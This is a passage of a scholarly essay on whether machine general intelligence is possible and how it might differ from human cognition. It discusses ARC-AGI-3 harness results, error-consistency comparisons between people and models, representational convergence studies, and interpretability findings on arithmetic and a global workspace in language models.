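Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to a different task. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, which computers learned to do years ago. The same reasoning would show that a machine cannot even learn to separate bright pictures from dark ones. He concludes that the proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

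The substitution matters because human behaviour is highly structured. If the examples include chess moves, almost all of those moves will be legal. Learning systems have built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, that suit some kinds of structure better than others. Convolutional networks, a type of neural network, succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suits natural images. Nobody knows whether there are inductive biases that suit human behaviour as a whole, but the proof gives no reason to think there are none.

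Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can scramble messages with pen and paper, using algorithms that nobody can work out from the results, so perhaps that part of human behaviour is unlearnable. But learning it may become easy if the data include the person's written working. If the data leave out the working or hide a secret key, learning may well be impossible, but only because the data omit information that a learner would need. A repaired proof would first need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then have to identify some part of that behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

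Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. It does not show that learning human cognition is feasible, and he does not claim that it does, so that question remains open.

Even a repaired proof would have limited scope. Dr. Ingenia works only from examples of behaviour, so the theorem would not cover someone who scanned a brain and copied its structure. It also concerns only programs that behave like humans. van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" cognition as a single target, but a machine could be as capable as a person while behaving very differently. If no machine could learn to behave like a human, that would be strong evidence for the difference claim, but it would leave open whether a machine could have general intelligence of some other kind.

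### Cost, date, method and outcome

The argument from the brain is good. Its weakest premise, that computers can calculate what physical systems do, is a conjecture well supported by physics. But the argument establishes only that a suitable program exists, which may be of little practical use. A complete table of the best move in every chess position exists in the same sense, even though nobody will ever write it out.

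The computation needed to simulate a brain could be anything from modest to impossible. Calculating exactly what happens to 300 interacting quantum particles, each with just two possible states, can require keeping track of 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a simulated brain needed that much detail, no ordinary computer could ever run it. The simulation would need vastly less computation if a simple model of each neuron is enough. The argument holds in both cases, because "to whatever accuracy the purpose requires" sets no limit on the amount of computation.

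Showing that general machine intelligence is possible in principle does not establish when it will be built. Chalmers lists forecasts by people who all thought such machines were possible. In 1965 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based this on the engineering judgement that finding the right software was a bigger obstacle than building faster hardware.

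The method for building AGI is also an open question. Chalmers names four candidates: emulating a brain, evolving a population of programs by variation and selection, training a system by machine learning, and writing the program by hand. He doubts that writing it by hand would work but does not rule out any of the others. An emulation would resemble a human because it would be copied from one, but a program produced by artificial evolution or machine learning might reach the same level of ability in a way that no brain does. So even if the emulation argument shows that AGI is possible, it does not show that the first AGI will think as people do.

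The argument from the brain also supports only human-level machine intelligence, because the human brain is its only example. To argue for intelligence above that level, Chalmers needs the separate premise that engineers will be able to improve on the method that produced the first human-level machine. He points out that brain emulation may not allow this improvement, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

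## What existing AI systems show about general intelligence

A working machine with general intelligence at about the human level would prove the possibility claim without any theory of brains or computation. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argues that such machines already exist. The paper is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which pick up many other abilities as they learn to predict how a text continues. An earlier essay in Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared such models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every modern laptop outperforms it.

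Few critics of LLMs deny that the models do impressive things. They disagree about what a machine has to do to count as generally intelligent, and about how anyone could tell.

### Chen and colleagues' argument

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can reason from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates.

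They then reject several requirements that people often impose. As Erika Johnson wrote for the University of California, they say that a general intelligence need not be perfect, since human experts make mistakes, or master every field, since no person does. It can work quite differently from a human brain, and it doesn't have to exceed human ability. They still require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.

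Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs already pass both tiers. They don't claim LLMs pass the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but hardly any humans would pass it either.

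Much of the article answers objections, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers. To critics who say that intelligence needs a body, Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. To the objection that LLMs mostly act only when prompted, they reply that the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi. They also compare the falsehoods that LLMs confidently state to humans' false memories. LLMs need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

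Some of these answers are better than others. The chess example works for a skill somebody already has, but not if general intelligence includes learning new skills quickly. Will Conner, commenting on the blog, objects that a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the Oracle example assumes it doesn't. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and later dismisses bodily tasks as an anthropocentric demand. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to the more contested term "AGI".

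### Replies about mechanism

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, a table could list a sensible reply to every typed conversation anyone could have, up to some enormous length. A machine that looked up the conversation so far and printed the listed reply would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is the conceptual one that good answers do not guarantee intelligence.

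He also thinks we have better grounds for calling a person intelligent than for calling a machine intelligent when both give the same answers, because we know a human brain produced the person's answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she learns the shop is full of imitations.

Maudlin is right that what we can infer from an answer depends on how it was produced. But, as with the Chinese room, a lack of real understanding would not refute the possibility claim. The worry about look-up tables matters to that claim for a more practical reason, which is that a system that had only memorised answers would fail on new questions.

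In *AI and the human mind*, a 2026 letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat humans and LLMs as two black boxes. He says we don't know what mechanism produces human thought, but engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without invoking intelligence. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain what it does.

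No machine or human could pass this test if people fully understood how they worked. If neuroscientists one day explained every sentence a person says in terms of her neurons, Vannacci's rule would imply that she had never been intelligent. The rule also overstates what engineers know. Bergen says that he and others in the field lack a detailed account of how LLMs acquired their abilities, and "it predicts the next word" does not explain why a model can solve one geometry problem and not another.

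### Replies about reliability

Another reply, in *Nature*, came from the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since watered it down to mean good scores on tests. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. That definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, though, so it does not by itself set a threshold for AGI.

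Their evidence about reliability is more damaging. They cite research on medical tests in which models still answered correctly after the researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests the models had not been relying on it. Small changes to the questions could also make them answer incorrectly. If these results are typical, high scores exaggerate what LLMs can do outside the test.

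In one experiment, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin, while the models still gave confident ratings. This is some evidence that the models reach their ratings differently, which would support the claim that machine intelligence differs in kind. Such a difference is compatible with general intelligence. The result also bears on ability, because knowing when to withhold judgement is a useful skill.

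Some of their other evidence quickly became dated. They play down the proofs that LLMs had found for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were obscure. By December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the organisers of a major AI test were citing a reported OpenAI proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. That topic is not obscure, though the result matters here only if the proof is correct.

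The philosopher Brian Leiter gave a more specific example in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports. He said law professors find that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because LLMs learn from written judgments, which leave out many of the things that influence judges. If he is right, LLMs lack an ability that experienced lawyers have, and reading more judgments won't give it to them.

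### Definitions with thresholds

Chen and colleagues leave readers to judge when the evidence is strong enough, but other researchers have proposed thresholds. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by how they compare with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks. An "expert" system must reach at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system must reach at least the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as emerging and said that nobody had yet built a competent AGI.

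The phrase "about the human level" in the possibility claim best matches the competent level. Showing that a system had reached that level would require an agreed list of tasks and a sample of skilled adults to attempt them. An olympiad medal is not enough, because olympiads leave out many tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory from the psychology of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten components, such as general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. GPT-5 did well at mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experience as people do.

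On this scoring, completely lacking one ability disqualifies a system. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and says he would not deny such people general intelligence. His comparison shows that requiring every human ability is too strict a test of an individual's general intelligence. It is less clear that it supports the case that LLMs have general intelligence, since a patient with amnesia usually has decades of earlier learning to draw on, and even so may be unable to hold a job or live alone.

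Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a model's weakness in one ability by relying on its strength in another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may seem to remember if its developers let it reread a very long record of what has happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 test disagreed about how to run the test, which made it a practical question whether such rereading should count.

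### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. It contains 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal moves, and has to work out what the objects are, what the moves do and how to win. The foundation checked that people could solve every game without prior knowledge.

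The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the machine needed 20, the machine gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score. A machine that uses fewer actions than the human gets no extra credit. A typical person would score well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

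At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two later models and attributed their low scores to recurring reasoning mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When OpenAI looked into why its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, it instead blamed much of the failure on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test, shows it the game and passes on its moves.

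OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

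François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for managing context, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning between moves and using compaction.

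The choice made an enormous difference to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on games that the foundation does not publish, for several settings of how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
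| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. News outlets nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats every model the same way. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to the possibility claim. That claim is about whether any machine can have general intelligence, and a model together with software that preserves its reasoning is still a machine. A person who plays these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it seems odd to deny a machine the same advantage.

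That reasoning does not extend to every harness. Researchers at Duke University worked with ARC Prize to test Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with a hand-made harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the people who wrote the harness. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, is harder to classify. It makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. This strategy could help with many games, but people came up with it, and ARC Prize has not verified the scores.

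Games meant to be unfamiliar can also become familiar once their format is public. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's games in July, nearly four times the previous record, but Anthropic developed the model after ARC Prize had published the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

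The gap between harnesses persisted in later results. In December, Faisal reported on a small technology site that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

### Different verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch of Astra that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra almost certainly qualifies by Chen and colleagues' standard, because they thought weaker models had qualified seven months earlier.

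ARC Prize defines AGI more strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It believes that an AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, and Astra falls short because it scored 62.7% there. The 99.9% score would not have been enough either, since ARC Prize had said from the start that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

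It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of general intelligence, which is based on economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks.

Chen and colleagues ask mainly what a system can already do, while ARC Prize asks how well it learns. Even "as efficiently as a human" is ambiguous, because Astra learned from less experience than people need but at a much higher price. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But Astra's cheapest run cost over $17,000, or at least $128 per game, since the whole test has only 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

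### Method and further progress

Astra's scores show little about whether it plays as people do. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order. When researchers let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so this comparison can't show whether they would have done the same. The notes also don't show how Astra arrived at its moves, because a system can write down a rule without having used it to find its answer.

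The scores are equally weak evidence that later machines will far surpass people. The scoring gives no credit for beating the human, so a system slightly better than people and one vastly better could both get 100%. Astra did show an advantage in the separate count of actions, using 51.7% fewer per level on average, but only on short puzzles with fixed rules. A machine with that advantage could still be a mediocre scientist. ARC Prize plans to release a new test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and Faisal says it will include tasks that require new ideas.

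## Differences from human cognition in abilities, errors and inner workings

A machine can match people's average score on a test yet fail different questions, or reach its answers by a method no brain uses. These are two versions of the claim that machine intelligence would differ in kind, and they need different tests. Researchers test the first by giving people and machines the same tasks and comparing where each succeeds. To test the second, they have to examine what happens inside the machine between the question and the answer. Both tests need a human baseline because people also differ from one another. A machine's errors are unhuman only if they differ from a typical person's errors by more than another person's would.

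### Strange intelligence and savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks chatbots are "savant systems", which far surpass people in some ways but do worse at simple things such as counting. She thinks they have already departed from the path people often expect AI to follow, in which machines start below humans, draw level and then pass them. To perform like a normal human on ordinary tasks, a chatbot would have to get worse at what it does best as well as better at what it does badly. Developers have little reason to make it worse, so there may never be a stage at which machines are just like people. Schneider warns that anyone who expects that stage to come before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

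Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, endorse her criticism and extend it. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange in both respects. They predict that it will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that even within one domain it may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make.

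Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, make some of the best-known strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics such as Gary Marcus take this as a sign that the classifier never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, citing experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. Humans also fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

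Chilson and Schwitzgebel, much like Legg and Hutter, define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments in which a system can succeed. A single failure, however bizarre it looks, removes only a small part of that range. They apply the same reasoning to impressive results. A high IQ score may go with other abilities in humans, but we can't assume that it does in a machine.

They are right about isolated errors, but how much an error matters depends on how many situations it affects. A classifier that fails only on tampered images fails in few situations, though the failure is dangerous if people have a motive to tamper. The language models that changed their answers to medical questions after small changes in the questions are likely to fail in more situations, because patients describe their symptoms in many ways. Enough failures of that kind would show that a system's intelligence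 was narrow, even if humans made the same mistakes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. This does not follow from the difference in architecture alone, because a machine could work very differently from a person and still be at least as good as people at everything. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a bookkeeper but can do every sum the bookkeeper can.

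### Error consistency

Two systems with the same score may have failed on completely different items. In 2020 the vision researcher Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this called error consistency. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces the idea to a style of psychology from the 1960s that compared behaviour trial by trial instead of by averages.

Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Some agreement happens by chance, and the measure, written κ (kappa), removes it:

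κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a machine each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures (80% of 80) and both wrong on about 4 (20% of 20), so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 70, κ is 2/32, or about 0.06, and their errors are almost unrelated. If they agree on 90, κ is 22/32, or about 0.69, and they mostly mislabel the same pictures. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative κ means they agree less often than they would by chance.

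A low κ may show only that a machine is more accurate than people. Suppose the machine improves to 95% while the person stays at 80%, and all five of the machine's mistakes are on pictures the person also got wrong. They now agree on 85 pictures, when they would agree on 77 by chance, so κ is only about 0.35. If the machine improves to 100%, κ falls to zero. A low κ should therefore count as evidence for the difference claim only if the machine is about as accurate as the people, or if κ is too low for the gap in accuracy to explain.

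*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency earlier researchers found between people and neural networks. It also shows why a baseline is necessary. The κ between monkeys was only 0.22, so a machine with a κ of 0.2 against a monkey would have matched that monkey's errors about as well as another monkey did.

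### Comparisons of human and machine errors

Most studies of error consistency use pictures, because vision researchers have published large sets of human answers, including the wrong ones. In *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on distorted images, error consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used a collection of 17 experiments in which people saw a distorted picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 labels, such as bear or bicycle. The average κ between two people was 0.43. The most human-like network they had access to, a version of the image model CLIP, scored 0.28 against people. Google's image generator Imagen held the previous record of 0.31. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen made human-like errors because it had learned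 to generate images rather than only label them, and that human vision might work similarly.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to the unchanged CLIP network, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing more than half of the gap to the human baseline. Their explanation is that human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears so briefly, so the blur gave the network roughly the information that people had.

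Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, and this alone makes a higher κ possible, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more human-like vision. Either way, a good part of the original difference in errors did not come from how the network processed the images.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the answers of 45 more recent models with those of ten people on 80 black silhouettes of objects. The people averaged 71.9% correct, and the average κ between two of them was 0.489. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the human baseline for κ. The table shows the results for the people and some of the models. CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone.

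| System | Accuracy | κ against people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Accuracy does not explain this pattern. For two observers with the accuracies of SigLIP and the average person, the highest possible κ is about 0.66, far above SigLIP's 0.365. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were almost equally accurate, yet the older model's errors were much more like people's. Opus 4.6's score is within the range of the most typical people in the group, but individual scores are uncertain because they are based on only 80 pictures, and Athreya and Malladi do not claim that the model is more human than humans.

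κ records which pictures a system gets wrong but not what it says about them, so two observers who mistake a bear for a dog and for a truck still count as agreeing. Athreya and Malladi therefore also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer. Opus 4.6 gave it on 65 of the 80 pictures, although it was right on only 62. It must have repeated some of the mistakes that people typically make. SigLIP was right on 67 pictures but gave the most common human answer on only 60.

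A model that resembles people on one task may not resemble them on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects, and to count the groups of same-coloured dots in a scatterplot. Models that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on the silhouettes, with a κ of 0.441, but miscounted the dot groups in all 40 plots. Athreya and Malladi had no human answers for these plots, but earlier research suggests that people can tell apart 6 to 12 colours in such a plot. At least one of the plots had only two colours, so the miscounting looks like a strange error of the kind Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

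These results refute the claim that every machine makes unhuman errors on every task, because a few models make humanlike errors on silhouettes. They support a weaker claim, that most current vision models fail on different pictures from people even when they are equally accurate. Agreement between people also varies more than the average suggests, with κ for individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. No model scored as low as 0.15 against the group as a whole. This comparison is slightly uneven because it sets one pair against an average over ten people, but it shows that two people can make quite different errors.

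### How researchers compare representations

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network. For each input, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The 500th number in one network has no particular connection to the 500th number in another, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead. If one network represents a cat and a dog similarly and a lorry very differently, they can check whether the other network does the same.

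Some measures are global and compare two networks' entire tables of how similarly they represent every pair of inputs. Other measures are local and might, for example, list the ten inputs that each network places closest to a given one, then count how many appear on both lists. The method even works for a vision model and a language model, because researchers can give a picture to one and its caption to the other.

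In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used these measures to support their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality. Their main evidence was that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models on a set of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

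*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Width can raise scores because, when each representation contains many numbers and there are few inputs, global measures show some similarity even between random data. Depth can raise them because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 scores will look high even if all are due to chance.

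To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the scores 200 times to see how high a score could get by chance. They then set scores at or below a chance threshold to zero and rescaled the rest, much as κ does for errors. If the chance threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common global measure, but left it near 0.85 on the local measure. As language models became more capable, their representations matched those of vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and named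 it after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis and does not refute it, because networks that shared a complete model of reality would also share neighbourhoods.

Even the local agreement is modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vision model and one language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours on the 1,024 pictures, when chance would give about 1%. The overlap fell to 0.8% when the search covered 15 million pictures. In a small collection, both models may match one picture of a car with the same other picture because there are few cars to choose from. In a huge collection, the vision model finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share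 broad categories but organise the details differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that one global structure does converge, the network of shortest links that connects all the inputs. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its single nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues may have removed the global trend by the way they corrected for the best match between layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to be more similar to vision models. They also point out that the drop Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours among millions of pictures are much closer than the ten nearest among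 a thousand. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

None of these studies compares a machine with a person. If all neural networks converged on one way of representing the world, brains might have converged on it too, which would count against the claim that machine intelligence would differ in kind. But machines could converge on something that brains do not share. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks might agree on a distinction that people have no concept for.

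### How language models add numbers

Researchers also want to know how a network uses its representations, and they have made good progress on addition. They look for a pattern that seems to represent a number, alter it, and check whether the answer changes as expected. Altering the pattern matters because a network can contain information that it never uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position on the helix records both how far along the spring it is and where it falls on the circle. Altering the helix affected the models' addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model adds two numbers by combining their positions, like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, turning the hand 7 marks from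 0 and then 5 more leaves it at 2, the last digit of 12.

Models appear to reuse this machinery for other problems. The AI research company Goodfire studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It does this before producing a word, and represents the numbers as positions on circles. Researchers at Anthropic found that a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines memorised sums with a separate estimate of the answer's rough size.

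Rotating a helix to add numbers is a description of a language model's internal activity, while adding one column at a time and carrying the one is a method people use consciously. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that models do arithmetic in an alien way. Someone who knows that 8 and 6 make 14 usually just remembers it, and cannot say how her brain produces the answer. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know in the same detail how neurons represent the 8 and the 6. Some of what the models do is quite similar to people's conscious methods. Goodfire suspects that its readers do not share Llama's way of handling months, but people who are used to writing dates in numbers may well do the same calculation.

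These studies show that language models add using definite procedures that engineers did not write and that differ from the written methods taught in school. The studies do not settle whether these procedures differ from what brains do.

### A workspace inside language models

Other research has found a possible similarity to brains. According to the global neuronal workspace theory in neuroscience, most of what the brain does, such as keeping the body balanced, is automatic and hidden. A small part, such as a plan for what to cook for dinner, becomes widely available, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

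Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something that plays a similar role. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how each pattern of internal activity affects the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They call these representations J-space and distinguish them from most of the model's processing, which has no such direct route into words.

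The interesting claim about J-space is that the model also uses its word-linked patterns for deliberate reasoning and other flexible tasks. If that is right, language models resemble people in one important aspect of how they organise their thinking. The existence of J-space is not surprising in itself, because a tool that looks for patterns linked to words will find them.

The similarity is abstract, since it concerns the role that certain representations play. A brain and a computer can fill the same role by very different means, just as a company's noticeboard and its email list can both spread news to everyone. The similarity does not settle whether language models are conscious.

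Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the finding, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They explain that they exchanged several rounds of messages with one of the researchers, and that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic invited this and other commentaries (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Experts on the theory have therefore examined the claim closely, but their review is not an independent replication of the experiments.

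### Why errors and inner workings come apart

Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, as the Chinese room illustrates, so a machine's errors are weak evidence about its inner workings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals and produced quite different wings. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks continued to behave alike even though their internal representations did not match.

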